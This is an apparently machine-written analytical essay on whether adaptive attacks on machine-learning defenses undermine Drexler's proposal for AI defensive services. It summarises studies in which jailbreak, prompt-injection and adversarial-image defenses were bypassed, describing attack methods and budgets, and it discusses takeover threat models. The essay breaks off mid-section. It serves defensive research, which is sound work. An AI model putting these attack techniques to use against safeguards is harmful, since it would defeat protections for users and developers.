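# Static, fixed-purpose and bounded: which property of a defensive AI system do adaptive attacks count against?

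## The argument about defensive services and the three properties in it

A defensive service is an AI system, or a set of them, that protects something, such as a computer network, another AI model or a power station. Spam filters and malware scanners are modest examples. Some researchers envision a far more ambitious version, in which a large collection of services, each better than any human expert at its own job, would protect the world from hostile AI agents. Eric Drexler set out a proposal of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019).

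One objection to the proposal comes from computer security. For over a decade, researchers have built defenses for machine-learning systems, and other researchers have broken a great many of them by studying each defense and designing an attack to fit it. If small academic teams can break such defenses, the defenses seem unlikely to stop a superintelligent adversary. This natural inference assumes that the defender is unchanging, narrow and weak. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, and each has a different remedy.

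### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client. In a talk a year earlier, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he had more loosely described AI systems as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Separate systems could handle translation, aircraft design, theorem proving and computer security, and further services would develop new ones on demand. Drexler calls this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. It is his alternative to the scenario Nick Bostrom made familiar in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a single agent with an open-ended goal grows so capable that nobody can stop it.

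Drexler accepts that such agents could appear, but in section 32 of the report he argues that a world with "well-resourced, SI-level security services" need not fall to them, where "SI-level" means superintelligent-level. He expects that automated AI research can yield highly capable services before anyone builds a superintelligent agent with goals of its own, and his argument depends on that order. People could then commit enormous resources to using those services for defense while no hostile agent exists to interfere. An agent that appeared later would face defenses already in place.

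Part of the argument depends on how Bostrom defines "cognitive superpowers", which include hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. An agent has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined, so only one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler replies that in a prepared world, superintelligence alone would not give an agent that advantage. An agent could be a brilliant hacker by today's standards and still face defenders who are as good or better.

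The preparation would begin with a design competition between AI systems, in which a "red team" invents attacks and a "blue team" invents defenses. Drexler would have the simulations give hypothetical attackers the benefit of the doubt about which kinds of attack are possible, but give the proposed defenses far more resources. Builders would then deploy the defenses that had held with an ample margin. After that, surveillance would continually provide estimates of the most that any untrusted actor could physically do with the means it had, and security services would block the threats those estimates revealed.

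Drexler calls this an "abstract sketch" and leaves the politics largely open. In *Security without dystopia* (2024), he returns to one of the political questions, how to watch for threats without creating a central power that officials could abuse. His answer is structured transparency, a set of technical controls on who can learn what and for which purpose.

In his *Book Review* (2019) of the report, Scott Alexander imagines this defense as anomaly detectors that flag a rogue agent, planning services that work out how to get rid of it, and military research services that design the weapons. He also suggests that agents may be easier to train than services, since training in simulated worlds somewhat resembles the evolution that gave humans their drives. If so, agents could arrive early, and the quiet period that Drexler's preparation depends on might never come.

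### The objection

Written out, the objection from machine-learning security has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Machine-learning defenses fail against attackers who adapt to them.
2. Defensive services resemble those defenses.
3. Defensive services will therefore fail against unbounded agents, meaning AI systems that pursue open-ended goals.

This wording is a reconstruction. The closest published argument is *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI about schemes in which developers use a "helper" AI system to train or check a main one. The FAR.AI researchers argue that every current machine-learning system with a non-trivial task can be exploited, and they knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. The main system may therefore exploit its helper, in which case the scheme fails. They gave a 20% chance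 that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) arrived, a 45% chance that they would solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never would. These are subjective estimates, and "solved" means only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

The FAR.AI essay does not blame narrowness, however. Its examples include both superhuman programs that play a single game and large language models, the most general systems of the time. Unlike the numbered objection, it also allows that a main system that is aligned but exploitable need not be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself enough to fix the flaw.

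Much evidence supports the opening premise. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defenses, describes a defense for an image classifier from a paper accepted at a leading computer security conference. The classifier's accuracy was about 92% on ordinary images, but it fell to 5% under attack after Carlini changed one character in the attack. It troubles him that researchers let a defense like this through even though they know more about testing image classifiers than about anything else in the field. Adaptive attackers have also broken defenses for language models.

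Machine-learning defenses divide into those that have been broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break, but the same could be said of most software, as FAR.AI's researchers partly concede. They see a difference in the trend. Major operating systems almost certainly still contain serious flaws, but finding one is now beyond most attackers, whereas exploiting a machine-learning system is often alarmingly easy. The premise is therefore well supported as a description of the record up to 2023, but that record doesn't show that it holds for every defense anyone could build.

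The argument depends more on the claim of resemblance, which is much less secure. Much of what Drexler proposes does not look like a classifier under attack. His plan centers on physical means, large reserves and surveillance of what an adversary could build, and he cites provable guarantees for conventional software, such as those for the seL4 operating system, as security that attackers cannot hack. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a survey of attacks in the laboratory and in practice, argues that many threats to machine-learning systems do not justify hardening the model, either because an attack is unlikely or because measures outside machine learning work better. Only the second reason helps much here, because the survey considers the risks of an average organization, and a planner who expects a hostile superintelligence cannot assume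 that attacks are unlikely.

The numbered argument also gives no way to tell which resemblance between Drexler's services and the broken defenses matters. Many of those defenses stayed the same while the attacker worked on them, had one task, and spent little computation on each input. Any of these properties might explain why they broke. If they broke because nobody updated them, Drexler's services could escape the objection through frequent upgrades. If they broke because their task was narrow, the objection would count against the basic proposal, since a service cannot give up its task and remain a service.

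Pessimism about AI defense also has grounds other than adaptive attacks. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), expects that even powerful and well-meaning AI systems would often fail to stop bad ones. His reasons are an imbalance between offense and defense, people's reluctance to trust the good systems, limited resources, and the need to stop bad systems before anyone creates them. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, add that a defensive AI has to obey laws that a hostile one can ignore. A defense that adapted perfectly to every attack would still face most of these difficulties.

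### Static, fixed-purpose and bounded

A static defense does not change in response to attacks. The term is vague unless we also say when the change would happen, which can be at any of three levels.

In per-input adaptation, a defense runs extra optimization on the message or image in front of it and then discards the result. A defense may also keep information from earlier inputs and use it on later ones, as a login page does when it locks an account after five wrong passwords. Developers may also retrain, patch or rewrite the system between releases. A defense can be static at one of these levels and responsive at another. For example, the login page may run the same code for ten years and still react to an intruder within seconds. Attackers can sometimes exploit this responsiveness, for instance by deliberately typing five wrong passwords to lock someone out of their account.

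A fixed-purpose system has one specified task and one criterion of success, and neither changes when the system gains knowledge or performs better. Such a system can be highly capable, have extensive knowledge and be up to date. For example, a chess program that beats every human player has a fixed purpose because it only plays chess.

"Bounded" has two senses. Drexler uses it for a task with limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and acceptable side effects. Critics of narrow AI defenses may instead mean limited optimization power, which is to say little search, computation or capability. A cluster of ten thousand processors that spends one night looking for flaws in a single program has a bounded task and a great deal of optimization power. A weak chatbot with a standing instruction to make its owner as rich as possible has little optimization power, but its task is unbounded.

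A fixed purpose does not guarantee a bounded task. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that a machine whose goal was to play the best possible game of chess might convert every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. The machine would have a narrow, unchanging purpose but no limit on the means it used to pursue it.

An "unbounded" agent has goals with no limit in time or scope, but its resources at any moment are finite. Open-ended goals do give an agent a reason to acquire resources, whatever else it wants, a pattern that Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Drexler accepts the pattern for goals of indefinite scope and duration but denies it for bounded tasks, where gathering extra resources would be a waste. An agent with a reason to acquire computers may still not get them, and Drexler's surveillance services are meant to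 limit the physical means of agents with unbounded goals. We therefore cannot infer from the word "unbounded" how much computation an attacker will use or how much it will know about the defense.

Everyday systems show how freely these properties combine.

| System | Within one input | Across inputs | Between releases | Purpose | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that its operator retrains every night | Static | Static | Changes nightly | Fixed | Low |
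| Released chess program that searches deeply and treats each position afresh | Searches, then discards the result | Static | Static until a new version | Fixed | High |
| Login page that locks an account after five wrong passwords | Static | Remembers failed attempts | Static | Fixed | Almost none |
| Small general chat model that a user downloads once and never updates | Static | Static | Static | Open to many tasks | Low |

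The chat model is the most static of these systems, though it is the only one without a fixed purpose. The spam filter has the narrowest job but gets a new version every morning.

### Where Drexler draws the lines

Drexler distinguishes these properties, although he was writing about how to control AI systems, not about attacks on them. He complains that people confuse learning with competence, when an expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert. In AI the two are routinely separated, so each released version of a system can be a "fixed, stable software object" while development continues elsewhere. Engineers, or AI services that do engineering, pool data from many running copies, then build, test and release an improved version. He lists repeated upgrades based on experience among the components of a healthy service economy. A service of this kind is static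 while it runs but changes between releases.

At the middle level, Drexler recommends that systems stay static. He wants several AI systems to check one another's answers, and he worries that they might collude. One of his safeguards is to use fixed copies that keep no memory from one problem to the next, because systems with no history find it harder to reach an understanding with each other. This is sensible for question-answering systems, but it could weaken a defensive system, which would treat a persistent intruder's hundredth attempt as if it were the first. Drexler does not discuss this drawback. He applies the safeguard to question-answering systems and does not require it of every service, so a defensive service could keep a log of past attacks and still fit his general scheme.

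Drexler disputes the common assumption in the field that more optimization power always means more danger. He argues that when a task is bounded and its objective penalizes resource use and side effects, stronger optimization makes the system more predictable, because it removes abilities that incur a penalty without serving the task. An efficient translation system, for example, will not plan routes for vehicles. A service can therefore have a bounded task and superintelligent-level optimization behind it. Someone who calls services weak because they are "bounded" has shifted the word's meaning from a limit on the task to a limit on capability.

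The same passage also gives the objection some support, though. If optimization has removed every ability that the designers of a defensive system thought irrelevant, attackers can choose a method that the system would need one of those abilities to stop. That weakness would result from the system's narrow purpose, rather than from being out of date or having too little computing power.

The closest Drexler comes to an answer is that a narrow task is compatible with wide knowledge. His example is machine translation, which only converts text from one language to another, yet doing it well requires knowledge of sport, chemistry, history and human motives. A guard could likewise know a great deal about the world and about methods of attack while doing nothing but guarding. Drexler adds that nobody ever wrote a formal specification of translation. The training data, the objective and the resource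 limits define the task implicitly. Developers can therefore build a guard without first defining "attack", but its working definition then comes from past examples, which an adversary may take care not to resemble.

### Whether services would stay bounded

All this assumes that builders can keep a service's task bounded in practice. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, doubted this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought the first strongly superhuman systems might well come from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, where an agent acts with few constraints and training strengthens whatever earns reward. People could then employ such agents as services, but "they wouldn't be bounded in the way predicted by CAIS". An agent given a limited job might still have unlimited aims that it picked up in training.

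Something has to coordinate the separate services, which raises the same difficulty. Ngo expected that an overseer allocating them on a large scale would need superhuman planning, wide knowledge of the world, and probably training episodes of arbitrary length so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. He accepted that many services could be naturally short-sighted, but was much less sure about this one. Defending a whole world seems to require exactly such an overseer, and the job has no natural end, since Drexler's plan calls for "ongoing" surveillance and "ongoing" security measures. Drexler's general answer is to divide long undertakings into pieces, each with its own deadline and budget, including the work of monitoring, supplying and upgrading the other pieces. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this, and saw the real disagreement as whether a system in pieces can compete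 with a unified agent. He expected that in the long run it could not, because unified agents would have a more efficient internal structure and would optimize harder for self-improvement.

Drexler restated his position in 2023, after large language models had come into wide use. He had pictured specialized systems for specialized services, but language models turned out to be one general technology that developers adapt to many jobs through further training and instructions. He took this as evidence that general ability can support a narrow role, and he described the resulting task focus as flawed but bounded. He conceded that such models readily play the part of agents with dangerous plans, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought.

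Ngo's doubt and the objection from adaptive attacks concern different failures. Ngo's worry is that a defensive service might be very capable but also pursue aims of its own, whereas the objection is that it would do what its builders want but fail to stop attackers. Evidence that attackers can fool the service is therefore weak evidence about whether it has acquired such aims.

### Terms for attacks

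An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or tunes against a particular defense. A defense that has stopped only stock attacks, which predate it, has not yet been seriously tested.

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, what it can change and what it wants. FAR.AI's researchers distinguish three levels of knowledge. A black-box attacker has only a general idea of how the defense works, while a gray-box attacker can send it queries. A white-box attacker has the source code and the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Attackers' computing resources also matter and may range from a few runs of their own network to a large cluster. The researchers warn against relying on secrecy because human attackers have often succeeded with black-box access and no practice runs. Results under one threat model can't be assumed to hold under another.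 A defense that fails against an attacker who has its weights might survive one who can only guess at them, and the second attacker may be more realistic.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ greatly. For example, an attacker might succeed in 1% of attempts and be able to try each task 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success on a given task is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, so the attack success rate is 1% by attempts but about 63% by tasks. A defense with memory across inputs could narrow the gap by cutting the attacker off after the first few failures.

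Two common attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. Someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the model follows them instead of doing the user's task. A guard against jailbreaks has to recognize harmful requests, while a guard against prompt injection has to track whose instructions the model should follow, because the hidden instruction may look harmless, such as a request to forward a document.

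### When a failure counts against a property

Broken defenses usually have several of these properties together, so a break alone does not show which property caused the failure. A failure counts against a property only if changing that property, while holding the rest fixed, would change the result.

Suppose spammers get past the spam filter every afternoon with wording they tested against it that morning. If hourly retraining would stop them, the failure counts against the filter being static between releases. If ten times as much computation on each message would also stop them, the failure counts against limited optimization power too. If the same messages would still get through after the operator swapped in a model that can also write poetry and plan holidays, the failure does not count against the fixed purpose.

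"The rest" includes the attacker's knowledge, budget and aim, but not the particular attack. Spammers who face hourly retraining will change their methods, and a fair comparison has to let them. Otherwise almost any change to a defense looks like an improvement, because the old attack was made to fit the old version. Few published studies fully meet this standard. Researchers tend to change several things at once, or to report a failed defense without comparing it to a version that differs in only one respect. Such studies support at most a partial conclusion about which properties might be responsible.

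Some failures count against none of the properties. If the swindler gives up on email and telephones the victim, the attack never passes through the filter, and neither retraining the filter nor adding computing power to the mail server would have stopped it.

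## Twelve language-model defenses that adaptive attackers broke

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; published at USENIX Security 2026) is the strongest recent evidence that machine-learning defenses fail against adaptive attackers. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, broke all twelve of the recent language-model defenses they tested. Earlier evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

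Earlier adaptive attacks had also broken defenses. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed eight defenses against prompt injection, with success rates consistently above 50%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramer, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed 13 defenses for image classifiers.

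### The attackers and their budgets

Nasr and colleagues tested the defenses with three kinds of automated attack and with human attackers. A gradient attack uses the target model's internal calculations to improve an input step by step. A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to propose inputs by rewarding it for those that work. A search attack also uses a language model to propose inputs, but it keeps a pool of promising attempts and revises them. The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best on each defense, so no defense faced every kind.

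The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts on each task. The search attacker had up to 800 queries, but when it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defense. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the target's actions live, but nobody told them whether a defense was in place.

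These terms favor the attacker. For example, the search attacker saw each filter's confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break, and by their standard a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can overcome in a day is not secure. This standard suits a planner who worries about superintelligent attackers, but it gives little idea of how much the same defenses would hinder an ordinary criminal.

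### How each family of defenses fared

The simplest defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting marks which passages to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks using material that contains planted instructions. Ready-made attacks succeeded on as few as 1% of tasks, while the search attack succeeded on more than 95%. A third prompting defense, RPO, adds wording optimized in advance to block known jailbreaks. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time.

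Three other defenses train the model itself on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, which the search attack raised to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ.

Filters leave the model unchanged and add a separate detector before or after it. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks, while Google's Model Armor is proprietary. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the search attack succeeded on at least 90% of tasks against every filter except PIGuard, where it succeeded on 71%. PIGuard also stopped all the stock attacks. The other three let through 15% to 28% of them, compared with 30% for the undefended model, so they offered little protection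 even against stock attacks.

PIGuard got a better result, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74% without a defense. A filter that blocks more of everything will also block more attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The last two defenses depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text. Failure to repeat the key suggests that the model is following instructions in the text instead. Its developers reported that Data Sentinel missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it every time and redirected the protected model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

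MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions, which would suggest that instructions in the document caused them. Stock attacks never succeeded against MELON on three of the four underlying models. On the fourth, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded on 76% of tasks without knowledge of how MELON works and on 95% with full knowledge.

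Human participants and the search attack both tried 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

### What the twelve have in common

The table classifies each defense as Nasr and colleagues tested it. The last column covers the computation the defense adds when an input arrives and excludes what its developers used beforehand.

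| Defense | Within one input | Across inputs | Between releases | Purpose | Optimization power added per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | Almost none |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | Almost none |
| RPO | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | Almost none |
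| Circuit Breakers | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | None |
| StruQ | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | None |
| MetaSecAlign | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | None |
| Protect AI Detector | Static | Static | Static | Fixed | One pass of a small classifier |
| PromptGuard | Static | Static | Static | Fixed | One pass of a small classifier |
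| PIGuard | Static | Static | Static | Fixed | One pass of a small classifier |
| Model Armor | Not public | Not public | No update reported | Fixed | Not public |
| Data Sentinel | Static | Static | Static | Fixed | One extra call to a language model |
| MELON | Static | Static | Static | Fixed, but a general model decides | A second run of the assistant |

"Static" in the fourth column means that nobody updated the defense in response to the attacks during the tests. Developers could update any of these defenses, and some may have done so since. All twelve have bounded tasks in Drexler's sense, since each only has to process the text it is given.

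Apart from Model Armor, whose design is secret, the defenses all have the same entries in the three columns about change. We therefore cannot learn from the study what effect change would have had.

In seven of the defenses, a general-purpose model decides whether to obey the planted instruction or harmful request, while in the filters, a classifier with no other ability makes the decision. If narrowness were the main problem, the general models should have done better, but they did not. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded on 89% to 99% of tasks against the general-model defenses and on 71% to 94% against the filters. This is weak evidence against blaming the fixed purpose, because the two groups also differ in how they work and in how many harmless requests they obstruct.

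The differences in optimization power are less informative. MELON roughly doubles the computation by running the assistant twice, and it still failed. But it uses the extra run for one fixed check, not to search for signs of an attack. Doubling is also small compared with the resources Drexler has in mind.

Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material, because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected. This was reasonable, since such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks and make the assistant less useful. But these defenses can be just as static and narrow as the twelve, so the attacks succeeded against every defense tested partly because of which defenses the study covered.

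### Other explanations for the failures

The twelve defenses share at least four further features, and any of them could explain the failures without help from the three properties.

All of them rely on a decision rule that a neural network learned from examples. Nasr and colleagues note that attackers have long been able to fool a classifier and its detector at the same time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that existing prompt-injection defenses check whether text looks or behaves like a known attack, when they should check whether the assistant's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can keep rewording the text but cannot change the user's request. If they are right, the fault lies in what the defenses examine, and a defense that changed every hour but still examined the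 same thing might do little better.

The defenses must also accept almost any text. There are countless ways to phrase an instruction, so a determined attacker can always find one that differs from the training examples. A guard that accepted only a date and a room number would give an attacker far fewer inputs to try, even if nobody updated it.

The attackers were also free to keep trying. Nobody cut off the search attacker after its fiftieth suspicious message. Nasr and colleagues also counted success by submission in the competition, which gives some idea of how much this matters. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. At that rate, MELON would usually hold against an attacker who was locked out after 20 attempts, but it counts as broken when 500 people can try as often as they like.

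These figures need careful interpretation because participants differed in skill and effort. In another challenge, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard and only 9.3% succeeded without it, though the filter probably didn't help the attackers. An attacker who can obtain a copy of the defense can also get around a lockout by practicing on the copy in private and approaching the real defense only when an attack is ready.

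The original tests were weak as well. Most developers had used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program with a small budget. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with no added defense, resisted every stock attack on AgentDojo, yet the search attack succeeded on 75% of the tasks. A developer who had added a useless defense to that model and tested it using only the stock attacks could truthfully have reported an attack success rate of zero.

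Some of the twelve may therefore never have offered much protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of stock attacks only from 30% to 28%, and Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompting defenses and the kinds that worked without them. Drexler proposes deploying only defenses that have already survived a well-equipped red team, and most of the twelve would have failed that test.

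### Studies that change the attacker

Two studies from 2026 test the attacker's side more directly. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to manipulate another. The defending model might be reviewing a vendor, sorting support tickets or helping a programmer while it holds someone else's password. The defender treats each message as a new conversation, while the attacker remembers its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests overall.

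The attackers won 3 of the 945 contests on the first message and 108 within 15 messages. The share of contests lost rose from zero to 7.9% for Opus, from zero to 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 1.0% to 16.8% for Gemini, and was still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues give somewhat higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the ICML conference.

More messages give an attacker more chances and let it learn from earlier attempts. To separate these effects, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which every attacker had 15 attempts but only some could see their earlier ones. Those that could won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but it suggests that learning accounts for most of the gain from extra messages.

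The attacker mostly learns things that are specific to its target. When the researchers replayed 62 winning sequences of messages, they worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on a different model in only 12%. A successful attack will therefore usually work again if the defender hasn't changed. A real attacker would start learning again if the model were swapped, so these figures don't show that swapping it would cut successful attacks by four fifths.

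Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses, and He and colleagues later compared stock and adaptive attacks on seven of them. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the most successful stock attack on each defense worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of test cases. He and colleagues measured the stock attacks on 420 cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so they measured those on 40 cases selected because the model was vulnerable to them. A fair comparison would use the same 40 cases for both. The direction of the result agrees with the other studies, but the 20-point figure is less reliable than it looks.

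Together, the two studies give good evidence that a score against stock attacks poorly predicts how a defense will do against an attacker that learns. To be useful, a score has to come with the number of attempts the attacker had and what it could remember. But an experiment that changes only the attacker cannot show which property of the defender let the attacker win. The defenders in the main benchmark had no memory, and more attempts led to more losses, but defenders with a memory might have lost just as often.

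### Experiments that change the defender

Jain and colleagues also tested that possibility on a small scale. In three scenarios with Opus as the attacker, defenders without memory lost 31 of 54 contests, while defenders that could see the earlier messages lost 17 of 54. The attacker's instructions were the same in both cases, so the comparison comes close to changing one property and holding the rest fixed.

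The researchers also tried giving the attacker instructions for facing a defender with memory, so that it could adjust, but it then won only 8 of 54. Those instructions seem to have been worse in general, since the attacker won 2 of 54 with them against defenders without memory. If we take the attacker's better result against each kind of defender, memory still reduced the attacker's wins from 31 to 17.

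But almost all of the improvement came from one scenario. When the defender had to extract tasks from a meeting transcript, memory cut its losses from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. When it had to protect a password, losses fell only from 13 to 11, and when it had to judge a conference paper, they stayed at 5. So being static across inputs explains some of these failures, but very few in two of the three tasks.

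Updating the defender's instructions had similarly uneven effects. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the main material, then let the attacker invent new attacks. Losses across six scenarios fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in the conference scenario but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario.

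Retraining can even make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. He and colleagues trained a model on attacks that an automated attacker had found, and the success rate of a type of attack outside the training set rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They blame a lack of variety in the training attacks, because the automated attacker kept repeating a couple of tricks that worked.

Their own defense, RETA, uses more varied attacks in training and has the assistant check, before each action, that the action follows from the user's request. In an early experiment on Qwen3-4B, an adaptive search attack succeeded in 57.5% of cases against the undefended model, 40.0% after training on attacks, and 27.5% when the training also included this reasoning. They report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the finished version. These are the developers' own tests, and the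 field's history is good reason to wait for outside ones. If those confirm the result, a defense that keeps no record of past attacks and does not change after release will have withstood attackers who adapt to it, though it uses more computation on each input than most of the twelve.

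## Image classifiers that adjust themselves to each input

Image classifiers allow a closer look at whether reacting to each attack helps, which the failures of the twelve language-model defenses do not show. Some researchers have added a step that runs a new optimization on every image, and others have measured the same classifier with and without that step. Both versions have the same fixed purpose of labeling images.

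### Adversarial training and worst-case risk

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many published defenses had only hidden the gradient, the calculation that tells an attacker which small changes push the classifier toward a mistake. They developed ways to approximate a hidden gradient and to average over a defense's random choices, and used them to break several defenses. Two years later, Tramer and colleagues bypassed the 13 defenses they examined, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

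One method, adversarial training, largely kept its measured robustness through these re-evaluations. Developers attack the classifier throughout its training and teach it the correct label for each altered image. Once training ends, the classifier is static at all three levels.

The quantity that adversarial training tries to reduce is the worst-case risk:

R(f) = E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

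Here f is the classifier, x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the pixels, ‖δ‖ measures its size, and ε is the largest size the threat model permits. The loss L is 1 if the classifier gets the label wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The maximum means the attacker picks the most damaging permitted change for each image, and E averages the result over all the images the classifier might receive. In most of the results below, ε is 8/255, so the attacker can change each color value of each pixel by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

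With this loss, R(f) is the share of images an attacker can get the classifier to mislabel, and robust accuracy is 1 − R(f). Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, although certified classifiers come with a proven limit on it. Researchers run the strongest attack they have and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. A weak attack misses some harmful changes, so a published robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

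*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary classifiers. The models label images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their robust accuracy averages 53.4%, and the best model reaches 75.3%. An ordinary classifier scores about zero under the same kind of attack. But on unaltered images, the 98 models score on average 7.6 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

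### Purifying the image or adapting the model

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defenses that optimize while the classifier is in use. They call these defenses "adaptive", meaning that the defenses adjust to each input.

Seven of the nine purify the input: they alter the image before classification to try to undo the attacker's changes, and leave the classifier as it is. A purifier has no access to the correct label, so it has to optimize something else. AID-purifier uses a second network trained to tell attacked images from clean ones, and adjusts the image until that network classifies it as clean. SOAP makes two altered copies of the image, by cropping for example, and adjusts the original until the classifier gives similar outputs for both copies. It tries eleven limits on the size of the adjustment,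 with five steps for each, and keeps the best result. ADP adds random noise to the image, then makes it look more natural in ten steps, using a separate network that has learned what natural images look like. It does this ten times and averages the classifier's outputs.

The other two defenses adapt the model. As an attacked image passes through the layers of a network, the internal signals drift further from those a clean image would produce. Closed-loop control computes new corrections for every image and applies them at each layer to pull the signals back toward the normal pattern. SODEF passes the signals through a system of equations that settles into a stable state, so small disturbances should die away.

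In the table, the static model is the same classifier without the per-input step. All figures except the cost are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Defense | What it adjusts | Developers' test | Re-measured | Static model alone | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Model | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times the static model's |
| HD | Image | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
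| AID-purifier | Image | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Contrastive purification | Image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Anti-adversary | Image | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| ATLD+ | Image | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
| Closed-loop control | Model | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| SOAP | Image | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| ADP | Image | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

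The figures for closed-loop control come from a weaker attack, with ε at 2/255. The defense's developers reported about 50%, and Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated the test.

### What the extra step gained

The top five defenses in the table each start from a static model that adversarial training had already made robust. Per-input adaptation made no difference to the robustness of one and weakened the other four by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. The smaller losses may not be meaningful, because when Croce and colleagues added HD to two other robust classifiers, robust accuracy stayed at 59.2% for one and rose from 45.0% to 45.2% for the other. The evidence that the extra step did not help is stronger than the evidence that it usually does harm.

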